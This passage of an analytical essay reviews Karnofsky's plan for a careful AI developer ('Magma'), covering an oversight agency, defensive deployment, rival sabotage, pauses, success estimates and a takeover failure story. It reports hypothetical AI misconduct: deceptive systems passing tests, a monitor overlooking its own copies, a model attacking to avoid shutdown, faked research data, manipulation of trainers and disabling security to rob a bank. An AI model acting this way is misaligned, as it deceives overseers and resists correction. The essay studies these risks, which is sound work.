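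Karnofsky suggests that IAIA could influence companies by talking to them privately, criticising them in public, or giving endorsements that help them recruit talented people. It could also recommend that governments penalise a company or shut it down. He wants it to insist on good security, pass on the public goods that Magma and others produce, and help companies negotiate deals.

He also mentions that makers of AI chips could support such deals by adding features that let other parties monitor how the chips are used or turn them off. Rivals could then give each other access, much as members of the Treaty on Open Skies agreed to let each other fly observation planes over their territory. Each side could check that the other was keeping its promises without having to trust it.

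The least cautious developers could refuse to cooperate with a voluntary agency, and some might hide a project from one with legal powers. Even with full access, IAIA would have the same problem as Magma, because an honest system and a deceptive one may pass the same tests. Karnofsky also worries that a government warned about a dangerous project might rush to deploy powerful AI before its rivals did, so he thinks whoever delivers the warning should already have good relationships in that government.

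*Response to Holden's alignment plan* gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that people have failed to create many institutions that reduce existential risk rather than add to it. Karnofsky knew that a body like IAIA would take time to develop. In 2022 he thought work towards one should arguably have started already, but he didn't want to push for an actual regulator yet. He thought people first needed to work out how to monitor AI projects and judge how dangerous a system is, and to gain experience collecting information from several companies at once.

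One part of this work has begun. Amodei promised outside evaluators access, and by November 2026 he had reported that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. They are supposed to check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

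But nothing like IAIA existed by the end of 2026. In September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), and Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). That month, António Guterres asked countries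 to develop a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Three proposals in the US Congress go further, since each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Even if one did, the regulator would be American, and Magma would still have to worry about developers elsewhere.

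### Deploying whichever system is most aligned

Lifland and Siegmann suggest a more cooperative plan. Magma would still align and test its own AI and try to stop misaligned AI elsewhere. It would also help other careful companies align their systems, and agree with them in advance to deploy whichever company's system turned out most aligned. They present the plan as an extension of Karnofsky's and don't think he would necessarily object to it.

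They argue that alignment is a matter of degree and depends partly on luck. A company might bet on research that doesn't work out, while one that spends less on safety makes a better bet. In one of their examples, Magma's system has a 10% chance of being fully aligned and a rival's has a 4% chance. Magma then tests its system, and more than half the time its estimate of that chance falls below 4%. For instance, the estimate could fall to 2% in 60% of cases and rise to 22% in the rest. The average is still 10%, but in most cases Magma would now prefer its rival's system.

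They also give a small mathematical model, in which a system's alignment is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of its developer's safety effort. Magma's effort is 1 and the rival's is 0.75, so alignment ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 for Magma's system and from 0.25 to 1.25 for the rival's. The value of the future is the square of the alignment of the system that shapes it.

The average square over a range with midpoint n and half-width h is n² + h²/3. Before any testing, the expected values are:

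- Magma's system: 1² + 0.5²/3 = 1.083
- The rival's system: 0.75² + 0.5²/3 = 0.646

Magma then runs a test that halves its uncertainty. The result is a new range with midpoint t and half-width 0.25, so Magma prefers the rival's system when:

t² + 0.25²/3 < 0.646

This is true when t is below about 0.79. (Lifland and Siegmann give 0.798, which seems to be a small slip.) They assume t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the chance that Magma prefers the rival's system is about 29%. They give a rounded figure of 30%.

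If t is 0.5, however, the test implies that Magma's alignment could be as low as 0.25, when Magma already knew that it was at least 0.5. A consistent test that halves the uncertainty would show whether Magma's system is in the lower half of its range, from 0.5 to 1, or the upper half, from 1 to 1.5. If it is in the lower half, its expected value is 0.75² + 0.25²/3, or 0.583. That is less than the rival's 0.646, so Magma prefers the rival's system 50% of the time.

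Other tests are possible. Keeping the rest of the model unchanged gives these results:

| What the companies learn before choosing | Chance of choosing the rival's system | Gain in expected value over always deploying Magma's |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of its range Magma's system is in | 50% | 3% |
| The exact alignment of Magma's system | 30% | 6% |
| The exact alignment of both systems | 28% | 11% |

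The crude test makes Magma switch most often but brings the smallest gain. When Magma's system is in the lower half, its average alignment is 0.75, the same as the rival's. Magma prefers the rival's system only because the rival's alignment is more uncertain, and squaring gives extra weight to very good outcomes. If low alignment means catastrophe, this preference is dangerous, because the rival's untested system has a one in four chance of being below 0.5, which is worse than Magma's could be. Magma should therefore want to test both systems before handing over to anyone.

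The model supports the idea that the company that tries hardest won't always have the safest system. But it assumes that a test can measure alignment, and measuring alignment is the hardest part of Phase 1. If tests mostly reward systems that are good at appearing safe, the companies could end up choosing the most deceptive one. The model also treats the companies' luck as independent. Companies that use similar methods will tend to fail together, which reduces the benefit of choosing between their systems.

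The plan would also be difficult to carry out. Magma's leaders would have to give up the prestige of deploying first, perhaps after years of work. Lifland and Siegmann suggest making it more prestigious to hold back a dangerous model, and companies that owned shares in each other would have less money at stake. After the lawsuit of 2026, a promise not to deploy one's own system would also need careful legal advice. In a footnote, Lifland and Siegmann guess very roughly that helping other companies and reaching the agreements could take 1 to 36 months, even in the best scenarios. The upper end is longer than Magma's entire lead, so Magma would need to start negotiating well before Phase 1.

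Lifland now puts more weight on agreements between governments. In December 2026, he argued that the US lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks are needed, so an international deal is probably necessary. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a deal.

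## What should the developer do once it has a system it trusts?

Once Magma has a transformative system it trusts, Karnofsky wants Magma to deploy it widely and quickly. Magma's own AI is no longer the main reason to delay, but careless developers are still catching up, and a safe system kept in the laboratory does little to stop them. He hopes safe AI will already be in use throughout the economy by the time a more dangerous developer has anything comparable.

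Phase 2 is therefore mostly about *defensive deployment*, which means taking a system judged safe and quickly using it to reduce the danger from other people's systems. Magma would also continue its earlier work on security, deals with rivals, and safety methods that anyone can use.

### Uses for a trusted system

Magma will soon want more powerful systems than the one it trusts, so one important use of that system is alignment research. It could help train and check its successors. It could also look for cheaper and more reliable safety methods, which Magma and IAIA would then pass on to other developers. IAIA could turn the best known method into a standard by requiring each system to do as well in alignment tests as an equally capable system built with that method.

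Magma could also use the system to find and repair security holes before a misaligned AI exploits them. The company could sell this as a product or give it away, and IAIA might require companies and government bodies to have their software audited.

Selling ordinary commercial products could help too. An escaped misaligned AI needs money and computing power, as does a careless company. If safe systems already do most of the work customers will pay for, both will find it harder to earn money. Karnofsky suggests that Magma might sell some products only in states that let IAIA monitor AI projects and shut down dangerous ones. That would give governments a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also let a company and an agency withhold very valuable technology from an entire country.

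Magma's systems could also search public data, and data from its own products, for signs that a misaligned AI is active. With enough authority, IAIA could require "monitor AIs" in sensitive places. Karnofsky admits that the details would be hard to work out, and privacy is an obvious problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that AI systems could do the monitoring and then have their memories wiped. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of extinction from AI.

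The same idea could help enforce agreements between rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI inspector that examines the code at a data centre and reports only whether the project follows the rules. A human inspector would learn secrets and might leak them. But both sides have to trust the inspector, and Magma's rivals may not trust one that Magma built.

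Finally, Magma could develop "advisor AIs" to suggest where the next dangers will come from or which companies should merge. Their advice would be especially hard to check. People can test a security patch by attacking it, but may not learn for years whether strategic advice was good.

Karnofsky says that some of these uses may not be feasible. They also depend on Magma being right to trust its system. A misaligned AI could plant vulnerabilities while repairing the world's software, or overlook its own copies while monitoring for misaligned AI. If Magma's trust is mistaken, defensive deployment gives a misaligned system the access it would need for a takeover.

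### How a safe lead could sustain itself

Karnofsky hopes these uses will reinforce each other. Customers and governments would adopt Magma's systems widely because they see them as safe. This would bring in money and computing power, which Magma would use to develop more capable systems with help from the ones it already trusts. Safe AI would then stay ahead of dangerous AI in both numbers and ability.

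He names three ways this could fail. The first is that safety gets harder, because methods that worked on the trusted system may fail on its successors. For example, if Magma trains a system to have honest-looking internal states, a more advanced system may learn to disguise its own.

Rapid AI progress makes this problem worse. In March 2023, Karnofsky cited an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson implying that AI might go from roughly human-level to far more capable in only months. This would raise fewer new alignment problems if AI research mainly produced more copies at about the same level, but Karnofsky thought it more likely that research would make each copy cleverer.

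Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of the fast version, in which a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think a developer running such a process at full speed would probably lose control, partly because nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. Magma could run it more slowly, but would lose some of its lead.

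The second possible failure is an unfavourable *offense-defense balance*. This balance is how much safe AI it takes to prevent a given amount of dangerous AI from doing catastrophic harm. Karnofsky considers a world in which dangerous systems cause a catastrophe even though safe ones have several times their resources. The third possible failure is that dangerous developers invest more and pull ahead.

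A small calculation shows how the three are related. The formula and numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Karnofsky. Let R be the resources behind safe AI divided by the resources behind dangerous AI, and suppose it takes k units of safe AI to hold off one unit of dangerous AI. Containment works while R is greater than k. If safe resources multiply by g each year and dangerous resources by h, where h is greater than g, containment lasts for this many years:

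t = ln(R/k) / ln(h/g)

Suppose safe AI starts with 100 times the resources of dangerous AI, and dangerous resources quadruple each year:

| Safe AI needed per unit of dangerous AI (k) | Safe resources quadruple each year | Safe resources triple | Safe resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lasts indefinitely | 8.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 50 | Lasts indefinitely | 2.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 200 | Fails at once | Fails at once | Fails at once |

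If safety gets harder, Magma has to spend more on each new system and g falls. If dangerous developers invest more, h rises. Faster deployment at the start increases R, but when safe resources triple each year, doubling the initial advantage adds only 2.4 years. Magma would do better to keep growing as fast as its rivals, if it can do so safely.

A large k is worse than either, because even a hundredfold advantage may not be enough. k also probably varies by threat. It might be small for hacking and enormous for engineered diseases, and the world would have to survive both.

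### Could a few hostile systems defeat many aligned ones?

In October 2022, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that a world with many aligned AI systems might still be unable to protect itself from a few that were out of control. His argument assumes that a hostile AI would have fairly straightforward ways to cause mass destruction. Stopping it might require plans so draconian and frightening that the people in charge of aligned AI would refuse to carry them out, while the hostile AI would have no such restraint.

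Karnofsky replied in March 2023, in a footnote to his piece on whether luck and fairly ordinary precautions might be enough. He thought Byrnes's concerns were good ones but not the right default expectation, because he saw little sign of such a dynamic in history. Capable people who want to cause widespread destruction, even if they would suffer greatly for it, do occasionally appear, but they haven't managed anything on this scale. The individuals who did the most damage usually did it by gaining followers or taking over a government, which is slower and more visible.

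Karnofsky also pointed out that a hostile AI would have to do more than kill many people to take over. If aligned systems greatly outnumbered it, a fairly small group of human survivors could still be enough to stop it. An AI that expected to lose in the end would have less reason to attack. Byrnes also seemed to assume that aligning an AI takes a lot of resources, whereas Karnofsky thought it might take few.

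The prospect of defeat may not deter an outnumbered AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons it might act anyway. If it expects its developer to shut it down, a small chance of success may look better than certain defeat. It might also want something short of world domination, or overestimate its chances. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance at all.

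That is a problem for Magma, since Karnofsky's plan relies on replacing each system with a better one. But it would also mean that misaligned systems tend to attack early, while they are weak, and a failed attack would warn everyone.

The historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because human attackers have needed accomplices, years of training and specialised equipment, and AI may reduce the need for all three. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a large advantage in biology, because an engineered disease copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure. They see a similar advantage in attacks on power grids and water systems, whose operators may go years without fixing software because they can't switch the equipment off. They make an exception for software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

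Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to work in every important domain. Where defences are weak, the threat of retaliation can still deter a government, but not a terrorist who is willing to die.

Karnofsky's reply is a better argument that a few hostile systems might fail to take control than that they would do little harm. For example, survivors could defeat an AI after an engineered pandemic had killed most of the world's population.

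### The cyber evidence of autumn 2026

Computer security is the one domain where AI already helps both attackers and defenders on a large scale. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months.

AI's effect on cyber defence was visible by the start of November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with speeding up both finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them.

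The British government has tested frontier AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. Karnofsky wants a trusted system to do this kind of work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" if they invest in it, because they control their own systems and can change them.

Attackers have gained as well. In late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily, and the agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything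 it had seen.

This favours Karnofsky on the technical question, because defenders don't need an overwhelming advantage in AI if existing precautions stop nearly all the attacks. But many organisations hadn't taken those precautions, which is closer to Byrnes's concern about what people with good tools are willing to do.

In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacking AI can tell whether it has broken in, but a defending AI often has no such signal of success. A mistaken repair can also shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

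If Chismon is right, Magma shouldn't expect an AI that is better at finding security holes to be enough. It would also need to make fixes easy to test and reverse, and perhaps accept liability when they go wrong. Otherwise attackers could learn about holes from the published fixes and exploit them before most organisations had installed the fixes.

The evidence has clear limits because the attackers were mostly people using AI tools, and a misaligned AI might be far more capable and much harder to detect. A few incidents were closer to the case that worries Byrnes. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

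Capabilities are also changing quickly. On 1 December, the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, and the test's designers had planted no flaw in it. Conclusions drawn from November's attacks may therefore not hold for attacks the following year.

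Software is also unusually well suited to defence, because a developer can send one fix to millions of machines within hours. Vaccines take far longer to test, manufacture and distribute. The autumn's events make Karnofsky's view of cyber defence more credible, but they provide very little evidence about whether aligned AI could stop an engineered disease.

### Drastic measures

If Magma and IAIA come to believe that dangerous systems are about to appear and that none of these defences can contain them, Karnofsky wants IAIA to recommend that governments suppress AI development, either generally or in the most dangerous settings. He would accept any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military action. Suppression could happen in Phase 1 too, but in Phase 2 governments might have advanced AI to help with surveillance, weapons or persuasion.

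Karnofsky notes that governments have suppressed dangerous technologies before, such as biological weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Barnett and Scher use similar examples but warn that the comparison is imperfect, because those technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful well before progress has to stop. Inspectors may also struggle to tell dangerous AI projects from harmless ones that use the same chips.

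As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system that has a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, because others are about to deploy something worse. Magma would again have to weigh action risk against inaction risk, and would again be tempted to judge itself too kindly. In Phase 2, the risky system would probably be a more powerful successor to the one Magma trusts, so by deploying it Magma would give up the advantage it had spent Phase 1 trying to gain.

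Many people discuss this stage in terms of a *pivotal act*, a single action that whoever has the first powerful AI could take to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has used the example of an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. He offered it to illustrate the scale required, not as a plan.

Karnofsky avoids this frame because he thinks the danger could end in other ways. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI improves. A convincing demonstration of danger and an AI-assisted campaign might persuade governments to adopt strict standards. Or AI might become so good at fixing security holes that defenders could contain even extremely capable systems. Any of these could make misaligned AI rare, and none requires one company to act against the rest of the world.

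One advantage of a pivotal act over defensive deployment is that it has to succeed only once, whereas defensive deployment might require Magma to keep its lead for years. But a pivotal act requires a very capable AI to act on a huge scale at the first attempt, and other countries would probably see it as an attack. Barnett and Scher oppose government projects that seek a decisive advantage, but they suggest that such a project might be safer if it aimed for one specific capability and made its AI no more capable than that required.

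The drastic measures Karnofsky describes could have much the same effect as a pivotal act. The main difference is that he leaves the decision to use force to governments. That difference is small if the governments depend on Magma's AI to identify and remove the threat.

### Rivals may strike first

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a leader would get the chance to use its advantage. They argue that rival states have reason to stop a leading project, because everyone is in danger if the leader loses control of its AI, and rivals may be at the leader's mercy if it keeps control.

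Those states could begin by spying on the project and then secretly damage its training data or its model. If that failed, they could attack its cooling systems or power supply through the internet, and eventually bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think the leading states are already in this position. A developer could bury its data centres, but construction might take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

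Magma's good intentions wouldn't protect it, because a foreign government can't verify them. Karnofsky's plan would make that government more nervous, since Magma would keep improving its AI to stay ahead and would share the benefits with selected states. The scenario gives Magma a lead of 6 to 24 months over rivals trying to catch up, but that lead could be much shorter if they were trying to do damage instead.

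It isn't clear that states would do this. Barnett and Scher note that past sabotage has typically happened during wars, and that destroying a data centre would dramatically escalate tensions between the United States and China. They also think the standoff requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. Each side might also run out of sabotage methods as the other fixed its weaknesses.

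That requirement conflicts with Karnofsky's advice that AI companies build extremely strong security. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Magma can't solve this by keeping its security weak, because someone might steal its model and deploy it.

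Inspection is a better answer. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to let each other check which projects are destabilising and which are ordinary AI services. Much of defensive deployment would probably pass such a check, since repairing software threatens nobody, but Magma's work on ever more powerful successors would not. Magma may therefore have to choose between staying far ahead and convincing other countries that it isn't trying to dominate them.

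### Should the world stop before this point?

Barnett and Scher think nobody should build such powerful AI until researchers understand it much better. They speak for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not the whole institute. They would prefer a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that could last for decades. They recognise that governments don't yet want one, so for now they ask for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI work if they decided to.

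They compare a Halt with three other courses: a US government race for dominance, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff based on threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a Halt, medium under the standoff, and high under the race or light regulation. These ratings are their own judgement and depend on their belief that alignment is hard.

If they are right, Magma may never reach Phase 2. They think the necessary alignment research could take decades, and that a company in a hurry will solve only the easiest problems. They also object to the kind of agreement IAIA would enforce. They argue that a rule that bans misaligned AI but allows more capable AI is currently impossible, because existing methods can't reliably tell aligned and misaligned systems apart.

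Karnofsky would answer that Phase 2 starts only when Magma can tell the difference for its own system. But Magma's confidence might not convince anyone else, and IAIA would need tests that also worked on systems from uncooperative developers. Barnett and Scher's objection therefore seems stronger against IAIA's part of the plan than against Magma's.

A Halt also has weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Barnett and Scher agree that verification is essential and want to base it on AI chips, which are easy to count and come from a concentrated supply chain. They concede that verification will become harder if developers learn to build dangerous AI with fewer chips.

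A leader could still help to bring about a Halt. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States, if far enough ahead, could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate with others. Because pausing would be a sacrifice, it would show that the country took the danger seriously. In Karnofsky's plan, by contrast, Magma tries to stay ahead until safe AI is everywhere.

The two plans have more in common during Phase 1. Karnofsky's drastic measures would also require governments to find and stop AI projects around the world at short notice, which they can't do without something like an Off Switch. In 2022, he doubted that heavy regulation would be productive yet, but wanted people to lay the groundwork. Even a company that expected defensive deployment to succeed would have good reason to help build an Off Switch in case it failed.

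### Misuse, and who ends up with power

In Phase 3, misaligned AI is no longer a serious danger, but people with aligned AI may be, because a system that does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to seize power. This problem begins in Phase 2, as soon as Magma's systems are in wide use. Karnofsky says people have explored it much less than misalignment.

He suggests that Magma could reduce misuse by deploying its most advanced systems mainly where there is proper oversight, under governments that won't use them for totalitarian ends. It could also build systems that refuse dangerous requests. What a system refuses might depend on the user, much as the weapons a person can buy may depend on a background check or a job in the police.

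Refusals are hard to get right. An AI shouldn't help someone design a weapon that could threaten governments, but it should probably help with clean energy, even though some of the science may overlap. Karnofsky leaves open who should draw that line. An AI researcher told him that refusals might be easy to train into a model and just as easy for someone else to train out.

Karnofsky considers two versions of Phase 3. In the calmer one, powerful governments still mostly respect each other's borders, and AI developers try to make people more capable and more concerned for the good of everyone. In the other, technology has advanced so fast that several groups have a realistic chance of dominating the world permanently. He suggests that Magma might then help a "beneficial coalition" gain or secure dominance, and lobby it to govern well. IAIA, if its mandate allowed, might instead try to broker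 an enforceable compromise in which different groups governed different parts of the world.

Karnofsky's usual goal is to leave existing governments in charge. He offers the very different option of helping a coalition to dominance for a situation in which somebody may take over anyway, and a decent coalition would be better than a brutal one. But Magma would have to decide which coalition was decent, with no authority from the people that coalition would govern. Karnofsky had warned that people identify the "good guys" too confidently, and Magma's leaders would be choosing among governments that could make them rich or put them in prison.

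Magma would also lose influence when it most needed it. The coalition has reason to listen to Magma while it needs Magma's AI to win, but once the coalition is secure, it can ignore the company or take it over. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove, so a mistake about the coalition's character might be permanent.

Barnett and Scher prefer to share control from the start, through a treaty that imposes the same duties on every country. They admit that somebody could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but think this is less likely if many countries build and enforce it together. IAIA's compromise has a similar appeal, since nobody would have to choose a winner. But someone would still have to be able to enforce the compromise against the strongest party, which by Phase 3 might be the coalition with Magma's AI.

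## How likely is such a developer to succeed?

Lifland and Siegmann each estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Lifland put it at 25% and Siegmann at 56%. Karnofsky gave no single figure, but he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this nearcast below 10% or above 90%. Lifland guessed that Karnofsky's own figure was about 50%.

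Nobody can calculate these figures from past cases, so they are only as good as the reasoning behind them. They also depend on the nearcast's assumptions. Lifland wrote that he might be significantly more pessimistic about a developer that was less careful than Magma or had less than six months to spare.

### Lifland's four routes

Lifland is more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an "ambitiously value-aligned" AI, which is one that could take full control of the future and make it go well. He saw four ways for Magma to get there and gave each a rough probability:

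- Unforeseen conceptual or theoretical insights: 10%
- Something like "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act: 5%
- A practical method that simply turns out to work, such as AI debate combined with adversarial training: 5%
- Using AI to scale up research on the inside of neural networks, then finding the part of a model that pursues goals and pointing it at human values: 5%

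The total is 25% if each figure is the chance that its route is the one that works. If the four routes instead succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95³, or about 23%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

Lifland expects all the most promising routes to depend heavily on help from AI. He doubts that Magma could keep the danger from other developers low for more than a few years. But AI might do thousands or even millions of person-years of alignment research in that time.

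Only one of the four routes is mainly trial and error, and Lifland and Siegmann are sceptical that trial and error is enough by itself. They compare the problem with early flight. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, flew each new glider as a kite first, and thought hard about why aircraft went out of control. Their tinkering led to a better understanding of the problem, and Lifland and Siegmann hope Magma's would too. Unlike a badly designed glider, however, a misaligned AI might hide its faults during a test.

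### Siegmann's calculation

Siegmann assumed that *intent alignment*, where the AI tries to do what its users intend, is enough. She gave a 10 to 60% chance that AI would be intent-aligned without months of extra work. She noted that alignment might be easy, as it is with obedient dogs, and that AI might not pursue goals dangerously at all. But intent alignment seemed a narrow target that most training doesn't reward, and she didn't see it in the AI systems of 2022.

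If AI isn't aligned by default, her estimate depends on whether Magma has advanced AI assistants to help. She thought this was 50% likely. With assistants, Magma would have a 50 to 90% chance of success, and without them 10%. Using the midpoints of her ranges gives:

0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.61

That is 61%, not the 56% she reported. The likely reason is Guesstimate, the online spreadsheet she used, which by default turns a range of positive numbers into a lognormal distribution. This is a lopsided curve with most of its weight towards the lower end, so its average is below the midpoint. Using those averages gives her figure:

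| | Siegmann's input | Midpoint | Lognormal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is aligned by default | 10–60% | 35% | 28% |
| Magma has useful AI assistants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Magma succeeds with assistants | 50–90% | 70% | 68% |
| Magma succeeds without assistants | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Magma's overall chance** | | **61%** | **56%** |

The gap therefore probably comes from a software setting rather than a belief about AI. A lognormal curve is also an odd choice for a probability, since it can go above 100%.

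The 50% chance of useful assistants matters more. Lowering it to 25% reduces the overall estimate to 46%, and raising it to 100% increases the estimate to 77%. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research at the leading companies, so 50% now looks too low. But Magma would need assistants that were good at alignment research in particular and whose work it could trust.

### Why the two estimates differ

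Much of the gap between Lifland's 25% and Siegmann's 56% comes from different definitions of success. Siegmann counts it as success if AI follows its users' intentions, an assumption she says she makes for simplicity. Lifland thinks humanity will eventually need more than that. He would also count it as failure if humans kept control but permanently lost most of what the future could offer, so his figure doesn't imply a 75% chance of an AI takeover.

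*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes another way to fail after a good start. It considers a smooth transition to superintelligence that is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but that happens without a full solution to alignment or extremely robust safeguards. Its guess is that most biological humans would still die 10 to 80 years later, or that people would have to leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. The first years of that future could count as a success in Siegmann's calculation.

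Lifland also gave three reasons he might be more pessimistic than Karnofsky. He expects attackers to have a larger advantage over defenders, he has less faith in practical fixes without new theory, and he thinks it is harder to discourage deception.

On deception, he and Siegmann doubt that people can reliably judge debates between AI systems. They cite research which found that a dishonest debater can often hide a fatal error where it is very hard to find. In another experiment, reading short arguments for competing answers didn't help people answer hard comprehension questions.

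Lifland is also less hopeful than Karnofsky about supervising an AI's work step by step. He thinks much expert thinking relies on intuition and won't divide into small steps that people can check. As he puts it, a million chess players rated 1500 probably couldn't combine to beat one rated 2800.

### What the ranges mean, and how much effort matters

Lifland gave a range of 10 to 50% around his estimate, and Siegmann gave 42 to 78%. Each was 90% confident that their estimate would end up within their range after a few months of thinking about it full time.

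Lifland's and Siegmann's estimates each lie outside the other's range. They worked on the same piece and had much the same evidence, yet neither thought more reflection was likely to bring them to the other's view. Their different definitions explain some of the disagreement, but the ranges may also be too narrow. Siegmann's calculation, for instance, treats the 50% chance of useful assistants as exact.

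They also asked what would happen if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. They measured the effect as the share of the remaining chance of success that would be lost:

(new risk − old risk) / (100% − old risk)

Lifland's answer was 3%, with a range of 0.5 to 10%, which lowers his main estimate of Magma's chance of success from 25% to 24.25%. Siegmann's answer was 0.4%, with a range of 0.1 to 2%, which lowers hers from 56% to about 55.8%.

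Lifland gave a low figure because he thinks success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody controls. He raised the figure somewhat while writing, since a lot of alignment work in the final period could determine how well Magma uses AI to align stronger AI. Siegmann thought people were fairly unlikely to be able to fix the problem, and that the number of people working on it was either far too small or far too large for a change to matter much.

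Siegmann's estimate of 0.4% looks too low by her own calculation. Each percentage point added to the chance that Magma has useful assistants raises its chance of success by about 0.4 points. If losing half the field lowered the chance of useful assistants by only about half a point, that alone would account for all the damage she expects. AI companies would build capable assistants anyway, but safety researchers may do much of the work that makes them useful for alignment.

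Both figures are consistent with Karnofsky's view that taking the risk more seriously would probably reduce it. He was mainly discussing how carefully Magma behaves, while Lifland and Siegmann were estimating the effect of the whole field's size, assuming Magma is already fairly careful.

### A failure in which the tests keep improving

Karnofsky's failure story on Cold Takes shows how companies could lose control while their safety records improved. He chose concrete events to make the danger easier to picture, and thought the details were very unlikely to match the future.

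The story begins with customer service AIs that give false information, insult people or explain how to do something illegal. Companies deliberately provoke these faults and train the systems to avoid them. The faults become rare, and some people conclude that the market has solved the safety problem, because nobody can sell a product that misbehaves.

Later, AI does much of the world's research, and the faults become more serious. Some systems fake data to make their new algorithms look good. Others break into bank accounts when told to make money, or emotionally manipulate the people who train them. Companies respond as they did before, and the incidents become rare again.

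This time, though, training has also favoured systems that plan far ahead over those that care only about today's feedback, because people sometimes discover a theft or a lie months later and penalise it then. A system can avoid these late penalties by behaving well, by never getting caught, or by making sure humans can no longer penalise it.

An employee who worries about this asks for tighter security, more safety research and regulation of the whole industry. A colleague rejects each idea because a less careful company or country would get ahead.

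The warning signs then become much harder to dismiss. Tools for reading neural networks often suggest that an AI is seeking as much power as it can get without humans noticing, but researchers disagree about whether the readings are reliable. An AI robs a bank after other AI systems working there switch off the security. A new political party devoted to the rights of AI takes over a small country. Many people call for a halt, but by the time they have understood one incident, companies have replaced the AI involved with a much better one. Eventually AI systems run everything, and humans either die out or live under their control.

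One reader thought simple limits on AI systems would prevent this. For example, an AI that helps someone invest could just predict share prices while ordinary software placed the trades, so the AI would have no opportunity to rob a bank. Karnofsky saw some hope in such limits but expected people to be constantly tempted to drop them, since an AI with fewer restrictions would usually work faster and seem to do no harm. The reader replied that people would notice serious harm such as a bank robbery, because the bank would call the police.

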